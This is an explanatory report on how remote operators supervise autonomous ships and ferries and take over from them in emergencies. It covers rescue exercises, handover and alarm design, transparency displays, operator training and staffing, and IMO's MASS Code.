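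First, a dummy went overboard in the middle of the crossing. A passenger threw a lifebuoy, and the operator called for help and held the ferry about 50 metres from the rescue area while divers recovered the dummy. Next, a simulated battery fire spread smoke over the deck, and the operator guided the passengers onto the rescue boat. Finally, the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object until the operator dropped the anchor. The firefighters towed the ferry and then tried to bring it to the dock from its own bridge.

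The operator and the rescuers generally found they communicated well at first. Difficulties came from the number of conversations and from the jobs a crew would normally do. The operator had to watch the ferry, listen to the marine radio, talk to the rescue services and answer the passengers, and described this as "too many external links". The rescuers were also coordinating with several other people on their way to the scene, and could take in little detail.

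The rescuers also needed someone who knew the ferry. They said some of their colleagues would not be comfortable using a computer screen, even with instructions. Directions were ambiguous because the ferry looks much the same at both ends, so "port" and "starboard" depend on which end counts as the bow. The rescuers had to jump onto a ledge and open the emergency gate to get aboard. They asked for outside handles, more places to board and a few simple emergency buttons that would be the same on every autonomous ferry.

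On a ferry with no crew, passengers become part of the response. They can throw a lifebuoy, keep pointing at the person in the water and count who is left on board. Without that count, divers may search for someone who was never missing, since the ferry may have no passenger list. But passengers can help only if they know that someone ashore has noticed the emergency. The operator suggested telling them this in a recorded message, then giving live instructions.

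In the exercise, the ROC operator still counted as captain after the firefighters boarded, so the firefighters followed the operator's instructions. The rescuers became responsible for each passenger who stepped onto their boat. The participants did not settle where rescuing people ends and salvaging the ferry begins, which could matter if a ferry were adrift with nobody on board.

The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if its crew were busy. A ferry drifting at half a knot would travel about 230 metres in 15 minutes, in a canal only 700 metres long. An uncrewed ferry therefore must be able to anchor, hold position or reach the shore without waiting for rescuers. The ROC operator preferred to evacuate passengers at the shore, because it is always close in a city.

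The exercise made several of these problems easier than they would be in a real emergency. Everyone knew the scenarios in advance, the weather was good and there was little traffic. The researchers assumed that the operator knew how many passengers were on board and could put out the fire remotely, which the ferry's real system does not allow. The operator also kept some control and could still drop the anchor from the ROC. If the whole link had failed, the ferry would have had to anchor by itself or rely on a passenger to do it.

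The mock ROC was on the ferry's own bridge with the windows covered, so the operator could feel the ferry move. The operator still found the work calmer than a safety drill on deck, and thought the calm could help with decisions but might make an emergency feel like a video game. Working from an office ashore would probably make the operator feel more detached. Researchers played the passengers, so the exercise also cannot show how frightened people would behave in smoke. It is good evidence of what operators and rescuers need from each other, but not of how many people they would save.

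### Manoeuvres that buy time

If the operator needs a minute to take over, the vessel has to do something safe in the meantime. In *Semantic Lookout*, which Christensen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, a vision-language model chooses the manoeuvre from paths drawn on a camera image. Before the model receives the image, the software marks which parts of it are water, discards any path that comes too close to anything that isn't water, and keeps up to 15 of the rest. The vessel holds position if the model selects that option, fails to answer or gives an invalid answer.

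The researchers tested the choice on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver-down flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real images. At least 11 people looked at each scene and marked which options were acceptable and which one was best. The researchers asked each model three times per scene and used the majority answer.

| Method | Choice acceptable to the raters | Choice among the raters' best | Delay |
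|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| Faster model | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Almost none |

The most accurate model did better than the simple rules, choosing a path that the raters accepted in 68% of scenes, but with only 40 scenes the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 80%. The models described scenes better than they chose paths. Their most common serious error was missing something small, such as a diver's flag or a distant swimmer that looked like a buoy. These were 2025 models, and later ones are much more capable, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date.

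In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the chosen path at one knot. After a minute, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire than at the start, while keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. The vessel gained 19.5 metres in one scene and an average of about 1.7 metres in the other nine, so in most scenes the manoeuvre did little more than holding position would have.

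The team also tried the whole sequence on the water five times. A person triggered the alert, the model chose a path, the vessel followed it, and an operator in the ROC took over with a joystick and docked safely. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, during which a ferry at 10 knots would travel about 150 metres. The method assumes the vessel starts from rest, so a simpler system would have to slow or turn a moving ferry while the model was still running. The researchers recommend using a model that responds in under ten seconds and querying it again as the scene changes.

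A separate detector is meant to trigger the alert by comparing each image with ordinary scenes. In a small test, it caught all ten unusual scenes but also flagged about 4% of the normal ones. It checks an image every one or two seconds, so if errors in successive images were independent, it would raise a false alert every 25 to 50 seconds on average. Successive images look alike, so false alerts would probably come in clusters, but the detector would still need to raise far fewer of them before it could be used to supervise a fleet.

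### Giving control back

The joystick in these trials did not take over completely at the first touch. Christensen and colleagues blended the human's command h with the automation's command m:

command = (1 − α)m + (0.5 + 0.5α)h

The value of α rises from zero to one while the operator keeps pushing the joystick. If the automation commands full ahead (m = 1) and the operator commands full astern (h = −1), the result is at first 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the vessel still receives half power ahead. The two commands cancel out when α reaches one third, and the vessel receives astern power only after that. If the transition took three seconds, the delay would be one second. That is tolerable for a small craft at low speed, but an operator who did not know about the blending could mistake the delay for a failed takeover.

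In the same design, α falls again and the automation takes back control if the joystick stays near the centre for longer than the transition time. This keeps the vessel under control if the radio link fails halfway through a takeover. But an operator may also let go of the joystick to let the vessel coast or to pick up a phone, and the automation would then resume control without anyone having decided that it was fit to do so. A safer design would treat a lost link differently from a released joystick, and would ask for confirmation before returning control after an emergency.

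Before confirming, the operator needs a reason to think that the failure will not recur. A quiet spell is weak evidence. Suppose that a ferry has swerved for no visible reason, that the operator thinks there is a 50% chance the fault is still present, and that a fault of this kind would cause a swerve about once an hour. After t hours without another swerve, the probability that the fault is still there is

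P = e^(−t)/(1 + e^(−t))

Ten minutes without a recurrence lower the probability that the fault is still present only from 50% to 46%, and it takes about three hours for the probability to fall to 5%. Finding and removing the cause, such as a dirty lens or a faulty position sensor, is much better evidence that the fault is gone than waiting to see whether it recurs.

If nobody can find the cause, the operator can limit the harm if the failure happens again. They could return control to the system in open water, at low speed and with no other vessel near, and stay at the controls. The system's picture of the traffic should match what the operator can observe independently, and the planned route should start from the vessel's current position, not its position before the takeover. The operator also needs enough time to take over again, so a ferry that is safe under automatic control in the middle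 of a bay may have to stay under manual control for the last 200 metres to the quay.

Returning control to the automation is another transfer, so the first recovery step applies again. The operator should confirm which functions the automation has accepted and watch it carry out a small, harmless command. Returning only some functions needs extra care. The *McCain* crew were only trying to divide steering and speed control between two people at neighbouring consoles, and the US Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* traces the collision to their confusion about "who had control of what".

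For a minor problem, the operator may not need to take control. Asplund and Ulfvengren suggest letting operators tell an autonomous ship about a risk and leave the manoeuvre to the ship. In one of their scenarios, an operator noted that one kayak in a group might turn back after the ship had planned its way round them. Telling the ship this would save the operator from having to take control and later hand it back, provided that the ship acted on the information in time and the operator kept watching until the kayaks were clear.

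## What alarms, displays and explanations can do

Good design can help an operator at every step from noticing a failure to taking control, but a feature that helps with one step can hinder another. An alarm draws attention to one fault and away from everything else, and an explanation of the software's route takes time to read.

### Alarms that lead to action

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, draws a lesson for ROCs from the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which had conventional automation. On 23 March 2019, it was sailing down the Norwegian coast into a storm with 1,373 people on board. Between 05:00 and 09:00, its four diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The engine crew acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. The next alarm came at 13:37. Eight minutes later, two generators shut down automatically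 to prevent damage, and by 13:58 the ship had lost all power. It was about ten minutes from running aground when the crew restarted the generators. Porathe based this account on interim findings and press reports.

Each of the 18 alarms looked trivial because it cleared quickly. Grouping them could have revealed the pattern. A single message that all four generators had repeatedly run low on oil since 05:00 would probably have been harder to dismiss.

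Grouping also helps in an alarm flood, when one fault sets off many alarms at once. If a power failure triggers 40 alarms and each takes three seconds to read, the operator needs two minutes to read them all. Collecting them under one heading, such as "power failure", saves most of that time, but the heading also suggests an explanation, which may be wrong. The order of events may reveal the cause, as in the earlier example of the offshore vessel, so a grouped alarm should still show which event came first.

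Alarm priorities show the operator which alarm to deal with first. A fixed priority for each component is not enough, because the same fault can be a maintenance job in harbour and an emergency near a rocky shore in a gale. Ranking alarms by the time left to act would account for this, if the system can estimate that time.

Operators ashore also need earlier warnings than a crew on board, as Man and colleagues concluded from the MUNIN trials. Suppose a generator's oil is falling by 4 centimetres an hour towards the level at which the generator shuts down. An alarm set at 1 centimetre above that level gives 15 minutes' notice. An alarm that tracks the rate of fall could sound at 4 centimetres, an hour ahead. In rough seas the oil sloshes, as it did on the *Viking Sky*, so the system would have to average its readings over time.

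Porathe would also have let the crew postpone the shutdown, because sheltered water was only half an hour away. Running the generators without enough oil might have permanently damaged them, and restarting them is what saved the ship. But the crew could have weighed that risk against the storm, which the automatic shutdown did not take into account.

### Getting an operator back into the loop

An operator who answers an alarm from a ship they have not looked at for an hour first has to find out where it is and what is around it. Porathe has sketched a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop" display for this moment, which opens by itself when the alarm sounds. In his example, a ship that should give way is approaching on the port bow. The display has five main parts:

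- A coloured border shows how serious the alarm is, and an icon shows the kind of problem and the direction it is coming from.
- A countdown shows how long the operator has before the ship carries out its own plan.
- A weather panel covers wind, sea, daylight and visibility, partly because different collision rules apply in fog.
- A short text and a chart or camera picture show how the system has interpreted the situation and what it intends to do.
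- Alternative manoeuvres appear as lines on the chart, and the operator can choose one with a click.

The display is part of a broader handover concept, in which the automation must never stop controlling the ship and leave it to an unprepared operator. The automation always has a plan, which it carries out if the operator doesn't answer a request for a decision before the countdown ends. Each operator also has a "readiness level", which specifies the longest response time the system should expect. This time would be longer for an operator watching six ships on the open ocean than for one guiding a single ship into port, so the automation would request help earlier. The readiness level would give the software the maximum response time used in Rødseth and colleagues' rule, though a busy operator may take longer to respond than the level specifies.

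Porathe doubts that operators who rarely handle a ship could safely steer it by hand, so they would normally give it a new heading and speed or drag its route on the chart. In an emergency, they would take control by pressing a button on top of a joystick. Putting the button on the joystick leaves less room for mode confusion, because operators take control with the same device they will steer with.

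Porathe tested neither the display nor the handover concept in these papers. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) acknowledges that the early work was desk research, without interviews or focus groups with users. It also identifies the display's main weakness, which is its dependence on the system's diagnosis. If the system does not detect a problem, the display never opens, and if it misdiagnoses the problem, the operator loses time on irrelevant information. A fair test would compare the display with an ordinary alarm and include some alarms with a wrong diagnosis.

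### Showing who has control

A permanent display of the current mode and who controls each function is meant to prevent mode confusion. It has to be where the operator is already looking. The Watchkeeper crew had the flight mode on a screen but were watching the video. Aboard the *John S. McCain*, a good display would have shown the helmsman, next to his wheel, that steering had moved to the neighbouring console. It would also have shown the sailor at that console that the two throttles no longer moved together.

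A display could also show a message when someone uses a control that is switched off. On the *Manawanui*, the message "autopilot is steering" could have appeared beside the thruster controls when the first attempt to turn failed. These accidents show why crews need such displays, but not how often a crew under stress would notice one.

Showing what the automation will do next also helps. Porathe describes a proposed control board for the ferry AutoFerry that lists the steps of a crossing with the time left for each, such as 39 seconds until docking begins. Its emergency panel has one command to stop and hold position and another to stop and drift. That distinction would have mattered in the *MF Estelle* drill in which the thrusters pushed the life vest away.

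### Predicted paths and close approaches

Predictive displays are meant to support projection, which seems to suffer most when an autopilot is steering. Navigators have long used two figures for this: the closest point of approach (CPA), which is how near another vessel will come, and the time until it gets there (TCPA). If r is the other vessel's position relative to the operator's own ship and w is its relative velocity, then

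TCPA = −(r · w)/|w|²

CPA = |r + w × TCPA|

Suppose a ship is heading north at 10 knots, and another ship, three nautical miles to the east and four to the north, is heading west at the same speed. They will be closest in 21 minutes, about 0.7 nautical miles apart. If the other ship slows to 8.5 knots, that distance shrinks to about 0.3 nautical miles. These predictions hold only if neither ship changes course or speed, so an operator needs to see how the predicted time and distance are changing as well as their current values.

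Zhang and colleagues propose showing CPA and TCPA directly on the chart, so that the operator does not have to match a table of numbers to the vessels. Porathe suggests drawing the possible routes as well, with green lines for manoeuvres that follow the collision regulations and yellow or red lines for those that do not.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) describes simulator experiments in which nautical students and licensed navigators used several layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every part of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Someone who sees the next few minutes already drawn on the chart may have less reason to work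 them out independently. A preference for a display is therefore weak evidence that people will supervise better with it.

### Bringing the view ashore

A camera-first workstation puts live video at the centre and the instruments around it, to replace some of the ship sense that operators lose ashore. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) presented one called Prometheus in 2025. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes the seven design cycles that took it from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and controls that give feedback by touch. The team used operator feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements, and tried the workstation with the small ferry milliAmpere1.

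The article reports substantially better situation awareness and less mental effort, but gives no scores or number of participants and describes no comparison display. It therefore does not show how much the panorama helped or whether a cheaper screen would have done as well. Video can also mislead operators, as it did the Watchkeeper crew. A test should include misleading video and measure how long operators take to check something other than the video.

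The operator loses video when the link fails. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's decision software in the ROC, with the same data, so that during a short interruption the operator can see a simulation of what the ship is probably doing. The screen would have to make clear that this is a simulation. If the same electrical fault had cut the link and stopped the engine, the copy would still show the ship sailing normally.

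### Hiding less important readings

Simplifying a screen can backfire, as *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) found in a study of engine-room monitoring from shore. It tested 16 marine engineers with an average of about four years at sea. Each used two versions of a monitoring screen, one that showed everything and one that showed only the most important readings and hid the rest behind a click. Each engineer did four 9.5-minute scenarios, with two faults in each. A fault lasted two minutes, and both screens always showed at least one of the readings that revealed it.

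| Fault | Response time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Air cooler leak | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = 0.18) |
| Exhaust valve leak | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = 0.56) |
| Worn cooling-water pump | Faster with everything shown (p = 0.042) | Higher with everything shown (p = 0.046) |
| Blocked turbocharger filter | Faster with everything shown (p = 0.003) | Higher with everything shown (p = 0.020) |

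The pump and filter faults were harder to detect. In those scenarios, engineers using the simpler screen also understood the situation less well and found it more demanding. The researchers had expected them to open the hidden readings occasionally, but most clicked continuously and concentrated on the area around the mouse pointer. All of them looked at the fault indicators at least once during the two minutes, but some did not realise that the values had changed.

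The evidence is only suggestive. Only the faster response to the blocked filter would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four faults. The engineers also took part online and watched just one engine room, so the results might differ for someone monitoring six ships, where a full screen for each would be too much to follow. But the study identifies a risk in any display that shows details only on request, because operators then have the extra task of finding them. It also suggests that displays should mark changed values, for example by showing the old value beside the new one, so that operators don't have to remember it.

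### Explaining the chosen manoeuvre

A transparent system, as designers use the term, shows what it has detected, what it intends to do and why. This is meant to help the operator catch the system's plausible but wrong decisions. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, using 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, also reports an effect on task performance.

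This is some of the best evidence for transparency at sea, because the participants were navigators and there were more of them than in most maritime studies. However, their task was to interpret what the system showed, and a navigator who understands a route better may still not recognise that it is bad.

Studies in other fields offer similar support. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, licensed nuclear crews in two simulator experiments benefited from seeing what the automatic controls of individual components were doing. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with software advice that was right 75% of the time. When they could see which factors the software had considered and how these affected each vehicle, they used the advice more accurately,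 decided faster and reported less workload.

A newer maritime experiment tested a more selective kind of explanation. People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else, so *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* compares the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. The display takes the software's penalty scores, f, for each manoeuvre and shows the objective for which

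f(alternative) − f(proposal)

is largest. The table gives an example with invented scores.

| Objective | Proposed turn to starboard | Alternative turn to port |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 3 |
| Breach of the collision regulations | 0 | 5 |
| Deviation from the route | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 9 |

The proposal's biggest advantage is in following the regulations, so the display would show the rule that the port turn would break. This explanation is quick to read but one-sided, because the method includes only objectives on which the proposal does better. The operator would not learn that the port turn keeps the ship closer to its route.

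Four experienced mariners watched four recorded encounters on this display and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. All four accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single other vessel. One of them paid little attention to the explanation in these encounters because the route was clear enough. When there were two other vessels, one mariner declined the proposal if they were crossing, and three declined if they were approaching head-on. Those three wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that broke a rule, an option the software did not have.

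The mariners rated the explanations as useful, particularly in traffic with several vessels, but were unsure whether they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. The study cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions, because nobody did the task without them, or how they would work under time pressure, because the mariners could pause and rewind the video.

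The researchers suggest giving explanations only on request. This would spare operators explanations they do not need, but the engine-room study shows that requesting information has a drawback. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found that people who could choose their level of transparency were no more accurate than those with a fixed level.

Zhang and colleagues propose a system that would estimate the operator's workload and adjust its explanations to match it. In their review of 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025, operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when other urgent tasks leave less attention for explanations. Studies did not need to include an experiment to qualify for the review, so the adaptive system is a proposal that still needs testing.

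### When explanations fail

Reading takes time that an operator may not have. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier experiments, found mixed results. In one experiment, people looked at the displays for longer when they contained more information, and in another, the extra text seemed to increase workload. Other experiments found no such increase.

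Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about uncrewed vehicles. Transparency made their decisions more accurate but did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline. A display that shows a route and highlights one vessel may therefore help an operator with little time more than a paragraph explaining the advice.

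Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the software. They became better overall at telling good advice from bad, but mostly by accepting more of the good advice. In a third experiment, from 2021, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. For a supervisor whose main job is to stop bad manoeuvres, failing to reject wrong advice could outweigh the benefits, so tests of explanations should report responses to good and bad proposals separately.

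In the experiment with 131 students, showing the software's confidence did not help them decide when to be suspicious of its advice. Labelling advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall effect. Students rejected more of the advice with the lower label, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, the label moved their threshold for accepting advice without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

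Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no clear benefit from showing users how confident software is in its advice. In a simplified task, 56 psychology students had to avoid another ship with the help of software that recommended a turn. Half of them also saw the software's confidence as a percentage. This half followed 75% of all recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% and 51% in the other group. Neither difference was significant, and the confidence ratings did not affect trust or safety either.

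One possible reason is that the ratings varied much less than the software's accuracy:

| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 58% |

A drop in the rating from 78% to 67% understates a change from never being wrong to being wrong four times in ten. The experiment therefore shows that these ratings did not help, but an accurate rating still might.

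Explaining the software beforehand looked more promising. In the researchers' first experiment, 72 students learned in advance that the software took the collision regulations into account. When it correctly advised them to turn left, contrary to the usual rule, they followed the advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in a 2020 experiment with an older version. But the new version's calculations had also changed, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. An explanation given in training would at least take no time during an emergency.

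An explanation cannot reveal an error that the system has not detected. Suppose that, in the example with the invented scores, the software has missed a kayak to starboard. The true collision risk of the starboard turn might be 20 instead of 2, but the display would still recommend that turn and cite the same rule. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* did not test this, because its simulated software had the exact position of every vessel. A confidence rating might not help either, since software that has missed the kayak has no basis for lowering it.

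The operator is more likely to notice that the software has missed an object if the display marks each detected object on the live camera picture. If a kayak visible on camera has no mark, an operator who looks can tell that the software missed it. This kind of transparency helps because it lets the operator compare what the software has detected with other evidence.

### When an expected alert does not appear

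An experiment with automated road vehicles shows that operators also draw conclusions from the absence of an alert. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor videos from fleets of three to nine vehicles and call for help if one got stuck. When a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds, the border of its video normally turned amber to show that the vehicle had stopped but would probably move again. In some events the researchers left out the amber border, expecting participants to miss more of the stuck vehicles.

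Participants intervened more often when the amber border alert was missing, both when a vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell suggest that the border reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. It therefore prevented some needless interventions, but also some that the vehicles needed. The alert was only ever missing from a vehicle's last event in a 15-minute trial, so timing could explain part of the effect.

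Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is working as expected and send no message when this is uncertain. That would be risky for a ferry, because a missing message could also mean a broken link, and an operator watching several vessels might not notice that it was missing. The ferry should send an explicit warning of uncertainty instead, and the operator's display should show when the last message arrived.

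The content of a reassuring message also matters. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when participants could not tell whether anything was progressing. A ferry that has stopped for another boat could show which boat it is waiting for and when it is likely to move. The operator could then check the boat on the camera and would know how long to wait.

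## Training, staffing and rules for rare failures

An operator may go years without facing a serious failure. How well they handle one depends partly on what they have practised and how many other ships they are watching at the time. IMO's voluntary MASS Code covers both.

### Why rare failures are hard to practise

Skill fade is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Evidence from airline flying suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising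 failed instruments.

If the same holds at sea, an operator who has not steered for months may still be competent with a joystick but slow to predict where the ship will be in five minutes. An ROC that schedules only joystick practice would then maintain the skill that fades least.

Practice on expected faults has a different weakness, which is that trainees don't have to work out what has gone wrong. If an instructor announces a rudder failure, the trainee practises the rudder procedure but not discovering the failure or dropping a wrong first explanation. The airline pilots in the 2013 study mentioned earlier had this problem when an emergency looked different from how it had in training.

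Trainees also know that something will go wrong, because simulator sessions are usually held to practise handling problems. An instructor can make failures less predictable by adding uneventful sessions, but this takes much more simulator time. Ten failures take five hours to cover if every half-hour session contains one, but 25 hours if only one session in five does.

### Set procedures or varied failures

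Landman's thesis on airline pilots includes a controlled comparison of two small groups who practised in a simulator with faults that made the aircraft hard to control. One group had predictable scenarios that stayed much the same, and the other had varied, unpredictable ones. Both then faced an unfamiliar problem as a surprise, and the group with varied practice did better. This is evidence about flying by hand, and it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

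Set procedures are still worth drilling because they can work before anyone knows what caused the failure, as the *Manawanui*'s emergency card would have. But the crew first had to think of using the card, and varied practice is better suited to teaching that. An ROC could drill a few opening actions until they are automatic, then use unannounced failures to teach operators when to start them and what to do if those actions don't work.

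### What Chan found that officers lack

The closest maritime trial compared two kinds of lesson rather than two kinds of practice. Chan's (2024) Newcastle University thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, investigated the skills an officer of the watch needs when automation fails, using a survey of 100 seafarers, interviews with 16 maritime professionals and two simulator studies. In the first simulator study, a larger version of the gyrocompass experiment described earlier, 90% of the 50 participants acted on a mechanical rudder fault but only 30% acted on the drifting compass.

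For the second study, Chan made two five-minute training videos. One covered behavioural skills: situation awareness, automation bias and complacency. The other was technical and covered autopilots, electronic charts and radar, including how they might be adapted for autonomous ships. Sixty men with at least a year of navigational experience at sea each saw one of the videos, then stood a 30-minute watch alone on a simulated container ship. They had paperwork to fill in, and routine alarms sounded every five minutes. After 12.5 minutes the gyrocompass began to drift by one degree a minute, and the autopilot followed it. An off-track alarm sounded 12.5 minutes later.

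| Result | Behavioural video (30 people) | Technical video (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a fault and alerted the captain | 15 | 3 |
| Also switched the autopilot to the working compass | 5 | 3 |
| Completed the correct diagnosis | 2 | 1 |

The difference in recognition is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002 on Fisher's exact test). Half of the 18 people who recognised the fault did so before the off-track alarm.

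The behavioural video may have worked mainly because hearing about complacency made people suspicious enough to check the autopilot, and that suspicion could wear off within weeks. The trial had no group without a video, so it cannot show how much either video helped. It was also a weak test of technical training, because the technical video did not concentrate on finding faults. The low numbers in the last row suggest that officers need training in finding faults. A warning about complacency can help an officer notice that the ship is turning, but to work out why, the officer has to know how the compass feeds the autopilot.

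Navigators have long checked their compasses against the sun's bearing, and doing so could have exposed this fault. Chan, however, regards celestial navigation as an outdated part of officers' training.

The study also gives reason to doubt that general awareness predicts who will catch a failure. After the exercise, Chan asked participants about their ship's speed and heading, the other vessels and the alarms. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than those who had caught it, though the difference was not significant. Selecting operators by their answers would therefore not have picked out the people who noticed the drift.

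### Rating how a team works

Lynch developed a way to assess operators and their software as a team, using behavioural markers. A marker is something an assessor can see or hear, such as one person repeating another's order back. Lynch first reviewed marker systems for human teams, then developed markers for people working with machines, and then added markers for the machines.

The markers fall into nine categories: closed-loop communication, decision-making, leadership, performance monitoring, backup behaviour, adaptability, situation awareness, shared mental models and trust. Under backup behaviour, for example, an assessor might record whether a colleague took over the radio from an operator who was busy steering, or whether the software repeated an alarm that nobody had answered. Trust and shared mental models are harder to rate, because an assessor has to infer them from what people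 do.

Lynch also observed human-machine teams at work. Observation can show that an assessor can spot these behaviours, but not that highly rated teams handle failures better. To test this, two assessors could independently rate each team during routine exercises, and a researcher could compare the ratings with the team's response to an unannounced fault. Until higher ratings are shown to predict better responses, the markers are better suited to giving a team feedback than to deciding who is fit to stand watch.

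### Who helps when several ships need attention

Even a well-trained operator can do little for one ship while busy with another. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes three ships operating in Norway in 2026 without a chief engineer on board. One chief engineer oversees all three from an ROC. The next goals are to get approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

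The SEAMLESS project behind this work demonstrated a fleet system in the Oslofjord. In normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give a full view of it. If several ships have problems at once, another remote crew takes over responsibility.

The relief crew may need minutes to understand a ship it has not been following, so it will often be safer for the first operator to keep the ship in the most trouble and hand over the ones running normally. The relief crew may also not be free if its own ships are in the same storm.

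In the opinion article *The MASS Code*, Ramidi (2026) argues that companies should base staffing on the worst demand they can credibly expect instead of the average. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an ROC runs 12 ships. Each needs an operator's full attention 2.5% of the time in ordinary weather and 25% of the time in a storm, and storms take up 2% of the year. On average, the ships need only 0.35 operators over the year, so one operator seems to be enough. The table shows how often a given number of operators could cover every ship that needs help, assuming the ships' needs are independent of each other within each kind of weather.

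| Operators on duty | Enough in ordinary weather | Enough in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% of the time | 16% of the time |
| 3 | More than 99.9% | 65% |
| 5 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

Five operators would have little to do for most of the year, which would make it hard for them to stay attentive. The company could instead keep four of them on call and bring them in when forecasters expect a storm. That would not help with a shared failure that comes without warning, such as satellite jamming, so some relief operators have to be in the building.

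Information can also be lost when operators change shifts. The incoming operator can read most of the details about each ship's position, the traffic and the weather from the screens, but may not learn of the outgoing operator's doubts. Suppose a ship has swerved twice for no visible reason, without an alarm, and the outgoing operator suspects the camera. If they forget to mention it at the end of a long night, the next operator will treat the third swerve as the first. An operator handing over six ships has to remember such doubts about each of them.

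On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people. An ROC could reduce the risk of losing important details between shifts by keeping a list of unexplained events for each ship and having both operators go through it before the outgoing operator leaves.

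### What the MASS Code asks for

IMO adopted the Code in May 2026. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The present Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). It therefore leaves out passenger ferries such as *MF Estelle*, although IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

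| Subject | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | At least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote operation and proof of skill | Which failures to practise, how often, and whether to announce them |
| Override | Controls that are simple, independent of the system they override, and effective immediately | How many seconds an operator needs before using them |
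| ROC staffing | A minimum staffing document for each ship, and an approved master plan if the ROC runs several | The maximum number of ships per operator |
| Fallback | Fallback states defined in advance and assessed for risk, with a response that can be tested | Which state suits which situation |

IMO wants staffing numbers to reflect fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, which supports the case against basing them on averages. If an ROC approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the approval. An operator with several ships should be able to delegate one ship's alerts to a colleague. Anyone taking over a watch or command should first have enough time to understand the situation.

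The fallback rules cover more than stopping the ship. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time, and the plan should include how it recovers from each. The ship should notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. It should also be possible to drop the anchor remotely or automatically, which would matter if the ship lost propulsion while a crew ashore was controlling it.

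The training rules are the least developed. Onboard crew and remote operators should hold joint drills for emergencies and system failures, but a company could meet this rule by rehearsing the same rudder failure every year and announcing it in advance. Governments may also count work in an ROC as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. That recognises relevant experience, but it could let someone stay qualified for years without handling a ship in person.

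According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, governments agreed to start with general provisions, write guidance as they gain experience with the Code, and then set mandatory training standards. They postponed a proposal to cover human-automation interaction. One delegation objected that there was too little experience of ROCs to decide whether one could count as part of a ship's bridge. The Code nevertheless allows governments to treat a ROC as directly associated with the bridge.

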